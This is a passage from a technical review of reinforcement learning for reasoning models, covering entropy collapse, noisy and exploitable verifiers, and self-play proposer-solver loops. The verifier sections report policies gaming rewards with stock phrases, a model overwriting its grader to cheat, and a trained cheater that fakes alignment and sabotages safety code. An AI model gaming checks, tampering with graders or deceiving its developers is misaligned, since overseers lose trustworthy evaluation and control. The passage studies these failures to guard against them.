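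| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Clip-Higher added only 2 points, less than one AIME problem is worth. Its benefit may be larger, because a more varied policy produces more mixed groups for dynamic sampling to select. Dynamic sampling can't restore variety by itself, because it only keeps questions on which some variety remains.

Other remedies act on entropy more directly. An entropy bonus adds a small multiple of H to the objective, with a coefficient of 0.001 in the comparison in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026). KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, penalizes change at the tokens that most strongly combine high probability with high advantage. In the same comparison, it applies a KL coefficient of 1 to 0.02 percent of tokens. A related method, Clip-Cov, leaves a few such tokens out of the update. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds an entropy term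 to the advantage, which favours uncertain tokens such as "because" and "however", where an argument can branch.

Hu and colleagues used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty, and their training stayed stable. One likely reason is that they made a single policy update for each batch of rollouts, whereas DeepSeek and the ByteDance group made 16. With a single update, the old and new probabilities are equal, so clipping never takes effect.

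### Whether the remedies last

Results from *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) suggest that a remedy can work for thousands of steps and then fail. The paper compared several methods in long runs on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy, 27.75 percent over five benchmarks. At 7 billion, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and never recovered.

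By then, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses were reaching the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format had dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. Nearly every rollout failed, so most updates had no differences in reward for the model to learn from. A remedy that only adjusts existing updates can do little at that point, and Clip-Cov rarely excluded any tokens.

In the same comparison, methods that preserved more entropy were not consistently more accurate, which undermines entropy as a target. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training but still scored 71.0 percent on MATH500 at 7 billion parameters, where *DAPO* had the best score, 77.2 percent. KL-Cov, which targets the same tokens as Clip-Cov, had the best average across five benchmarks at 7 billion parameters, 35.72 percent, so Clip-Cov's failure doesn't show that every method targeting those tokens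 will fail.

Tang and colleagues tested remedies on a model with 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active for each token. Methods that strengthened the signal from rare tokens learned faster but were less stable. CISPO was the fastest and the most prone to collapse, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. Without a KL penalty, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001 and a reference model replaced every 400 steps kept the run stable.

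This seems to conflict with the two projects that needed no KL penalty, but numerical error may explain the difference. Large training systems often use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute updates, and rounding gives the two slightly different probabilities for the same token. In the run without a penalty, the gap between them kept growing. Tang and colleagues compared three ways of handling it:

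- The usual ratio, computed from the generating program's probabilities alone, led to collapse within about 800 steps.
- Adding IcePop, which puts a threshold on the ratio, delayed the collapse until about step 2,700.
- Dividing the training program's probability by the generating program's kept the run stable throughout.

The second option would have looked safe in a 2,000-step test. Teams planning a long run should log both entropy and the gap between the two programs.

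Prolonged training, the approach associated with ProRL, uses resets rather than keeping one setting throughout a run. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending a run caused a sudden drop on Codeforces problems, and in other cases progress stalled as the KL divergence jumped. The remedy was to make the current policy the new reference and clear the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. A fixed reference increasingly holds back the policy as it improves, because every useful change adds to the KL penalty. Resetting the reference removes the accumulated penalty, but any damage the policy has already suffered becomes part of the new reference.

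Restoring an earlier checkpoint discards the damage from a collapse. *Long-MDR* (2026) does this for research agents when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising. It requires both signs because entropy also falls when a policy is learning well. It adds extra pressure to explore only after a collapse, because doing so early can interfere with learning from new successes.

Tang and colleagues went back further, to the base model. They sampled solutions from their trained model, kept the shortest correct one for each question, trimmed redundant steps and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. For their trillion-parameter model, this raised the AIME 2026 score from 84.2 to 88.1 percent and shrank the numerical gap. A second round of reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, raised the score to 92.5 percent. The smaller model gained more from imitation. It scored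 78.0 percent after fine-tuning on a trained model's solutions, compared with 65.3 percent after its own zero-setting run. A team with a small base model and access to a stronger model's solutions should therefore try imitation before a long reinforcement learning run.

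## When the verifier is wrong: false acceptances and reward hacking

The remedies for entropy collapse assume the verifier is right. Real verifiers accept some wrong outputs (false positives) and reject some correct ones (false negatives), and training reinforces these mistakes. A verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts.

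### How each kind of verifier errs

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. The measurements in this table come from their review:

| Verifier | What it compares | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | The final answer with a reference answer | Rejects correct answers | 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500 |
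| Unit tests | A program's outputs with the expected ones on chosen inputs | Accept wrong programs | A patch known to be wrong passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| Judge model | The whole response with a reference or rubric | Accepts wrong answers | 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500 |
| Trained verifier | The same, using a model trained for the job | Varies | AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones |

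Answer matchers mostly fail on notation, for example by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Their settings matter a lot, and four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers mathematically identical to the reference. Matchers can also accept wrong answers. One checker accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

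The answer key may also be wrong. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates active noisy labels, which are wrong answers that the policy can produce, from inactive ones, which it can't. GRPO learns nothing from a question with an inactive label, because every rollout scores zero. An active label makes it reward the wrong answer and penalize the right one. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers used a model's own wrong answers as labels. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when these made up 10 percent of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. About a sixth of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct, and the second loss might have been larger without them.

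Adding unit tests to a weak suite can replace false acceptances with false rejections. When language models wrote tests to repair weak suites, 61.9 percent of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Judge models can be very easy to fool. A single symbol, or a stock phrase that opens a chain of reasoning, raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 percent for GPT-4o. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Combining judges helps less than expected because their errors overlap. Nine frontier models together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

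Trained verifiers that write out a verdict share this weakness, and simple patterns fooled them in up to 77.9 percent of cases. Discriminative verifiers, which output only a score, resisted these patterns well. AceMath-7B-RM's low false-positive rate was measured on artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

### Random errors and Youden's index

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. A correct output then earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The expected gap between them is

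J = TPR − FPR

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores correctness has a J of 0. If the MATH-500 figures above are rates in this sense, J is about 0.90 for the answer matcher and 0.50 for the judge.

GRPO turns this gap into advantages. If a share c of the rollouts on a question is correct, the mean reward is q = c · TPR + (1 − c) · FPR, and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO's normalization then gives these average advantages in a large group:

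- correct rollout: (1 − c) · J/σ
- wrong rollout: −c · J/σ

When J is positive, training makes correct rollouts more likely and wrong ones less likely. When J is zero, training favours neither. When J is negative, correct rollouts become less likely and wrong ones more likely, until the wrong ones dominate.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. If half the rollouts are correct, q is 0.55 and σ is 0.497. A correct rollout then has an average advantage of +0.70 and a wrong one −0.70, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect verifier. Training moves in the right direction at about 70 percent of the normal speed. The slowdown is greater on questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong:

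| Rollouts that are correct | Accepted rollouts that are correct | Advantage gap, perfect verifier | Advantage gap, J = 0.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 25% | 60% | 2.31 | 1.45 | 63% |
| 50% | 82% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 98% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |

In the first row, two thirds of the rewarded rollouts are wrong, yet the model improves. Wrong rollouts receive more total reward only because there are nine times as many of them as correct ones. Each has a 20 percent chance of a reward, below the group's average of 27 percent, so on average the update makes wrong rollouts less likely.

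In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, with one kind of correct output and one kind of wrong output, the share w of wrong outputs changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, w falls towards zero however noisy the verifier is, and the noise affects only how long that takes.

They tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, flipping verdicts at random for 1,410 steps with 8 rollouts per problem. The scores are averages over five runs:

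| TPR | FPR | J | Validation problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

With a J of 0.7, the model improved by 5.8 points, compared with 8 points with a perfect verifier. The runs were too short to show whether it would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

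The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ because the advantage gap also depends on σ. If 13 percent of the rollouts on a problem are correct, the formula gives a gap of 1.55 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. On a hard problem, false positives reward so many wrong rollouts that a correct rollout's reward is little better than the average.

A KL penalty changes the prediction about final accuracy, because training then settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty's. A smaller J weakens the reward's pull, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

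### How much random noise a run can take

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each. They first reported that the best validation score stayed within 2 points of a clean run at noise rates up to 15 percent, but they dropped the claim of a threshold in the revised paper. In its larger set of runs, with Qwen3 8B, average scores late in training were within 1 point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20 percent and about 2 points off at 30 percent. The confidence intervals are wide enough to include larger losses, and the validation set had only 90 problems.

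Most of those runs flipped the results of every rollout in a group together. At a noise rate of 10 percent, flipping rollouts or single results separately did more damage:

| What is flipped | Best score, GLM4 9B | Best score, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| All results in a group | 90.0 | 88.6 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| All results of one rollout | 86.6 | 86.4 |
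| Single results | 87.5 | 85.4 |

J can't explain these differences, because the error rates are the same in every noisy row. When a whole group flips, its advantages reverse exactly, but this happens in one group out of ten, and the other nine are fully accurate. When rollouts flip separately, 57 percent of groups of 8 contain at least one error, which changes which rollouts look better than others. Some of the scores come from a single run, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

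Other experiments show both more and less tolerance of wrong rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Results with Qwen models need particular care, and 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used one. Random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or harmed them. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test, since it could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of their text. Another is that clipping strengthens habits the model already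 has. In either case, a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a noisy verifier is good enough.

### A wrong pattern that always passes

A verifier's random errors average out because they don't consistently reward any particular wrong output. But many errors in practice are systematic, so the verifier accepts the same wrong pattern every time it appears.

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer, but also accepts the one in 50 wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, starts at 0.98, but a wrong answer with the phrase gets the same reward as a correct answer. Training removes the other wrong answers, which get no reward, so a growing share of the remaining wrong answers contain the phrase. Once all of them do, the false-positive rate is 1 and J is 0, although the verifier hasn't changed.

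Whether the phrase then takes over depends on how common it is at the start. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of output earn the same reward, the initially most common one takes over. By that logic, the danger should be greatest on hard questions, where a faulty pattern may be more common than a correct solution.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verifier errors by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with deliberately faulty verifiers. The tasks were sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly.

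In results reported by Gupta and Joshi, one verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, so its accuracy rose before levelling off, finishing at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a perfect verifier. Another verifier accepted any response containing "python". The model learned to write Python code and invent the output, and its accuracy collapsed to 0.6 percent.

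Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to a pattern's conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the pattern would have under a perfect verifier. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A pattern that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout then has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that appears only in wrong rollouts has −0.58. Common patterns led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage usually died out.

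The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome of training. With one verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the true one, training levelled off. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start but the final result was worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided error probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

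Systematic false negatives did less harm because the model could learn to avoid them. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words until the language detector no longer classified the text as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than they would have with a sound verifier.

When a perfect verifier was used for one step in ten, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued still improved, but later. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the model usually kept using the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

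### A leaky test suite

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already exist in MBPP. A related project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks in ten runs of 400 steps each, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in the other five. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

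The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the runs with the extra tests. On 292 held-out tasks, which Zhang scored with the extra tests for both groups, they scored 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The weak tests therefore inflated the training reward but did not measurably reduce the model's average ability.

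Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. An estimated 47.57 percent had real bugs (confidence interval 36.4 to 60.5 percent). The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. This analysis was exploratory, and the estimate was 68.84 percent before Zhang refined the rules for excluding faulty tests. In the same experiment with two other models, the shares with real bugs were 45.37 and 62.78 percent.

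The leaky suite rewarded buggy code. In 11.9 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to code that failed the extra tests. But the share of false positives among rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes.

A likely reason is that no general trick exploits these errors. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one task doesn't help with the next, whereas writing "python" worked on every question. In the task with the most persistent leak, all 55 buggy programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one wrong solution even there. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the runs were short, so a stronger model might still find a trick that works across tasks.

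A check that took little compute helped predict, before training, which tasks' tests would accept incorrect programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with each task's share of false positives during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these false positives.

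### When the policy finds the trick

The studies in Gupta and Joshi's review largely agree that the most important factor is whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. The error rate then affects how much is lost. This explains much of the apparent conflict between papers that call imperfect verifiers good enough and papers that call noisy data destructive. The first group mostly tested random flips, while the second tested wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes.

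Judge models often make errors that a policy can learn to exploit. In one run, 94 percent of responses became just "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted that phrase as an answer. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty responses and usually within about 170 steps. A judge should therefore be tested on an empty response, a lone colon and a few stock phrases before training starts.

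Training reward can keep rising while the model's performance falls. Plesner and colleagues replaced MBPP's tests with judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 70.4 percent and then declined to 65.2, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it reached 87.1 percent, close to the 90 percent of a clean run. Both judges accepted over 90 percent of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Each judge had only one run, and the two graded different outputs as training went on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judge quality.

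The reviewed studies tried several remedies:

- Fine-tuning a judge on the tricks that a search had found prevented all eight collapses in one experiment. A new search still found tricks that worked 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.
- Sending only an answer matcher's rejections to a small model for a second opinion recovered 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6 percent more time per step. This can reduce false negatives but may add false positives.
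- Replacing a standard mathematics checker with a far more accurate trained verifier added only 0.8 points.

These results suggest that closing exploitable loopholes matters more than improving average accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether to favour precision (the share of accepted outputs that are correct) or maximize J. Plesner and colleagues originally recommended precision, but concluded in their revised paper that the evidence doesn't support a general preference.

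The worst loophole is write access to the verifier. When Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it, it ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of attempts and solving 1.2 percent of problems. Its early attempts at tampering failed and it went back to solving problems, but later attempts succeeded. A test that ended before then could have made the setup look safe. Models can also learn to cheat from training examples. After six models imitated solutions of which only 1.2 percent contained cheating, two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

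### Reward hacking in frontier models

Reward hacking also occurs in much larger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 13 frontier models, given tasks that required tools, exploited the grading scripts in 0 to 22.3 percent of cases. Strengthening the graders cut the rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing the number of tasks solved.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments from the company's production training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to tests. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with fictional attackers and sometimes sabotaged code for safety research. Telling the model during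 training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came partly from the model learning to do something it had learned to treat as forbidden.

Zhang's buggy programs looked like honest attempts, so they may not carry the same risk as deliberate cheating. A model can earn the same training reward when a weak test accepts its mistake as when it deliberately disables the test, but being rewarded for disabling the test may change its behaviour much more.

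Cheating also makes frontier models harder to evaluate. If a model cheats on many tasks in an evaluation, its score depends heavily on whether those attempts count as failures or successes. A training loop whose graders miss the cheating would reward it.

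## Proposer and solver with an outside check: code, documents and simulated environments

A model that writes its own tasks can earn reward by finding ones that its verifier handles badly, so a proposer-solver loop has to check tasks as well as answers. An outside tool, such as a Python interpreter, can check both.

### One round of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

Zhao and colleagues built the Absolute Zero Reasoner around triplets: a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. Each type of task hides one of the three:

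| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | When Python accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | It equals the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | The program turns it into that output |
| Induction | Half of a set of input-output pairs, and a short description | A program | It gives the right outputs, including for the hidden pairs |

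For example, a program might sort a list and return the last element. The deduction task gives the input [3, 8, 5], and the answer is 8. The abduction task gives the output 8 and accepts [3, 8, 5], [8] or any other list whose largest element is 8. The induction task shows several lists with their results and asks for the program. The hidden pairs stop the solver from passing with a program that only looks up the examples it saw.

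One model plays both roles. It first writes a starting stock of valid tasks without any training, and then each round goes like this:

1. For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees a few earlier triplets and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different.
2. For induction, the proposer gets a stored program and writes new inputs and a description for it.
3. Python runs the programs to obtain the outputs. The data gate rejects any program that crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives different outputs on two runs.
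4. Valid tasks join the stock, whatever reward they earn. If a round produces too few, older tasks fill the batch.
5. The solver attempts the tasks, and Python checks its answers.
6. A single update trains the model on the rewards from both roles.

The update compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, which gives six baselines, much like SPIRAL's baselines for each game and role. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't compare attempts at the same task, so correct answers to an easy deduction task and a hard one get the same credit.

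### What the proposer's reward favours

The proposer's reward is 0 when the solve rate s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise. For example, a task that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.75. A proposal that fails the gate counts as badly formatted and earns −1.

This reward is highest for the hardest task that the solver can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. A task solved once in 8 attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one solved four times gets only 0.5, even though a solver trained with GRPO would learn most from the second task.

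Chance softens this preference, because the proposer is paid on an estimate from a few attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is 5 percent, all 8 attempts fail about two times in three, and the average reward is only 0.29. In general, the average reward for a task with success probability p and n attempts is

1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ

The proposer's expected reward peaks on tasks that the solver has about a 26 percent chance of solving if each task gets 8 attempts, and about a 6 percent chance if it gets 64. Measuring the solve rate more accurately with more attempts would therefore push the proposer towards much harder tasks, which the person running the loop may not want.

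### Gains by model size, and against human-written tasks

The gains grew with the size of the Qwen coder models:

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | +3.7 | +7.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | +5.0 | +15.2 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | +3.6 | +22.8 | +13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.1 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

All of this growth came from mathematics. The coding gains show no trend, even though coding is closer to what the loop trains. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored lower on mathematics than the untrained 7-billion-parameter one (20.2 to 23.9), so some of the 14-billion-parameter model's large gain probably came from learning to use ability it already had. On tests that resemble the training tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the two larger models kept improving.

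Zhao and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter coder model beat the best model trained on human-written tasks by 1.8 points. The models in that comparison started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and sorting them by starting point changes the result:

| Starting version | Trained on | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Self-made tasks | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
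| Coder | 22,000 coding tasks (AceCoder) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Base | Self-made tasks | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Base | 57,000 mathematics tasks (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Base | 8,500 mathematics tasks (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |

When training started from the same base version, Open-Reasoner-Zero's human-written problems gave better results than tasks the model made itself, in both coding and mathematics. Self-play has a clear lead only among models that started from the coder version. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on human-written mathematics tasks also did better, adding 4.5 points compared with 3.2 for self-play.

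The transfer from code to mathematics is more impressive, though the paper overstates it. Zhao and colleagues compare their mathematics gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on human-written coding tasks. Most of those models started from the instruction-tuned version, which already scored 37.0 and had less room to improve. The two that started from the coder version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2.

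In the Llama run, the model also produced a worrying passage of reasoning about outsmarting both intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues cite it as a reason to keep monitoring such loops, since no person chooses the tasks that the model trains on.

### Removing the gate

The interpreter does two jobs in this loop: it decides which tasks enter training, and it decides which answers earn reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the two. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on output prediction, with 8 tasks per update and 16 rollouts for each, and varied three settings:

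- **Gate.** When it is on, a task enters the training pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, anything that the software can parse gets in.
- **Solver reward.** A grounded solver earns 1 for matching Python's output. A self-consistency solver earns the share of the 16 rollouts that agree with its answer, so 12 matching answers earn 0.75 each even if they are wrong.
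- **Proposer reward.** The proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate. A grounded proposer's solve rate comes from comparing answers with Python's output, and an ungrounded one's from comparing them with the output that the proposer itself claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a small language of 15 operators and two integer variables, where every valid expression has exactly one integer as its result. The table gives the accuracy at the end of training for the seven combinations they ran:

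| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
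| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, even a solver that never saw a true answer came within 4 points of the fully grounded run, as long as the gate was in place. Every run without the gate ended near zero, and accuracy also collapsed on two related tests, predicting inputs and writing code.

The results for the small language are noisier. The test had 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so the two ungated runs with grounded solvers did not differ measurably from the untrained model. The gains with the gate on are only about two standard errors.

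Grounded solvers failed on Python because the ungated proposer filled the pool with programs that have no single correct output. For example, Python can change the order of the words in a set each time it starts, so a program that turns a set of three words into a list might print any of six orders, while the answer key records only one. A solver that understood the program perfectly would match the key about one time in six, and the proposer would earn a reward of about 0.83 for the task. The small language has no such programs, so grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate.

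The proposer's reward may have made the Python collapse worse. It gives the maximum of 1 to tasks that the solver never gets right, whereas the Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward would give them 0. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested was enough without the gate, but they didn't test the Absolute Zero Reasoner's, which would still reward tasks that the solver sometimes gets right by luck.

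Self-consistency solvers also collapsed in both languages, but in a different way. Within about 200 updates on Python, the rollouts agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong. Once all 16 rollouts agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward can't move the model away from the shared mistake. The gate prevented this although it didn't change the solver's reward. A plausible reason is that when a task has no valid answer, the solver can only learn to agree.

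### Why a better-informed proposer made things worse

With the gate off and a self-consistency solver, the run with a grounded proposer collapsed sooner than the run with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the cleaner, better-structured programs that a proposer writes when it has access to Python's output. A solver's answers become consistent with each other fastest on such programs. The proposer's access to the true answers doesn't help the solver, because the solver never receives them through the proposer's reward.

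This finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The two Python runs differ only in how quickly they reached zero, and Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. The table does show that grounding the proposer is no substitute for grounding the solver or keeping the gate. With the gate on, the run with the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

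### How much a gate can leak

Real gates sometimes let bad tasks through, so Pu and colleagues also admitted a random share of the tasks that failed the check. Both roles used ungrounded rewards in these runs:

| Failed tasks admitted | What happened on Python |
|---|---|
| 0% | Accuracy 0.674; gap between agreement and true accuracy in training 0.16 |
| 5% | Accuracy 0.668; gap 0.44 |
| 20% | Accuracy 0.651 |
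| 40% | Accuracy 0.004 |

The training signal became unreliable long before test accuracy fell. At 5 percent, the solver's agreement had already diverged widely from the truth, yet accuracy had barely changed. Accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 40 percent. Even this collapse was not visible in a broader validation score that included other kinds of problem. That score was 0.329 at 40 percent, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and fell below that value only at 70 percent.

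These percentages measure how many invalid tasks pass the gate, and the share of bad tasks in the pool can be much higher. If 50 of 100 proposals are invalid, a gate that passes 5 percent of them adds 2.5 bad tasks to 50 good ones, so about 5 percent of the new tasks are bad. If 90 are invalid, the same gate adds 4.5 bad tasks to 10 good ones, and nearly a third are bad. A gate that used to be good enough can therefore become inadequate when the proposer starts to produce more invalid tasks.

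Pu and colleagues compare their result with the theory of noisy verifiers, which predicts that training will still improve the model as long as Youden's index J is above zero. At a 40 percent leak, J for the gate is 0.6, yet the run collapsed. They attribute the collapse to feedback, in which bad tasks change the proposer so that it produces more of them. The comparison is loose, though, because the theory concerns a verifier that checks answers against the truth, while in these runs the gate checked tasks and the solver's reward did not depend on the truth.

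A gate that runs each program twice also lets some nondeterministic programs through. A program that prints the result of a coin flip passes half the time. Running each program five times would cut that to one in 16 and take little compute compared with sampling from a language model.

### When the proposer runs out of tasks

A strict gate kept training stable but didn't sustain progress. In the fully grounded Python run, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It rose more slowly until about step 440, as the solver practised on stored problems, and then stopped rising. In the strict-gate run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's outputs qualified for training by the end.

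Loosening the gate did not help. Pu and colleagues trained one run with a strict gate for 150 steps and then let in 5 percent of failed tasks. By step 500, its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. Surprisingly, a 5 percent leak from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Either a late leak is much more harmful than an early one or results vary a lot between runs, and without repeats it's impossible to tell which. Pu and colleagues suggest changing the curriculum or adding outside tasks from time to time.

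The study used only one base model and runs of at most 700 steps, or about 90,000 solver rollouts. In Self-Guided Self-Play, theorems degenerated after about 4 million generations even though Lean had checked every proof. Checking only validity may therefore be enough for a short run but let useless tasks build up in a long one.

### Answers from documents and search

A code interpreter can't check answers to factual questions, so SPICE takes the correct answers from documents. Two other loops apply this idea to search agents, which are models that look things up over several steps.

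*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts by giving the proposer an answer, such as a person's name. The proposer searches for facts about that person and writes a question that leads to the name. The model then has to answer the question from the documents the proposer found, without searching. If it succeeds, the question is kept, and the solver attempts it with a search engine but without those documents. Another language model judges whether each answer matches the one given to the proposer.

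The proposer can trick a gate like this. If it has read five biographies, it could ask who was born earliest. The question has a clear answer among those five people and none in an open search. Lu and colleagues therefore mix unrelated documents into the check, which makes such questions harder to pass. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Gate | Simple questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
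| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Removing the gate lowered scores on simple questions by about 10 points but didn't cause the collapse that Pu and colleagues saw. Every question here starts from a real answer, so a bad question wastes an attempt but can't make the solver's reward depend on agreement. Too many unrelated documents made the check itself less reliable.

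Training for 150 to 200 steps raised the average over seven question-answering benchmarks for every model:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
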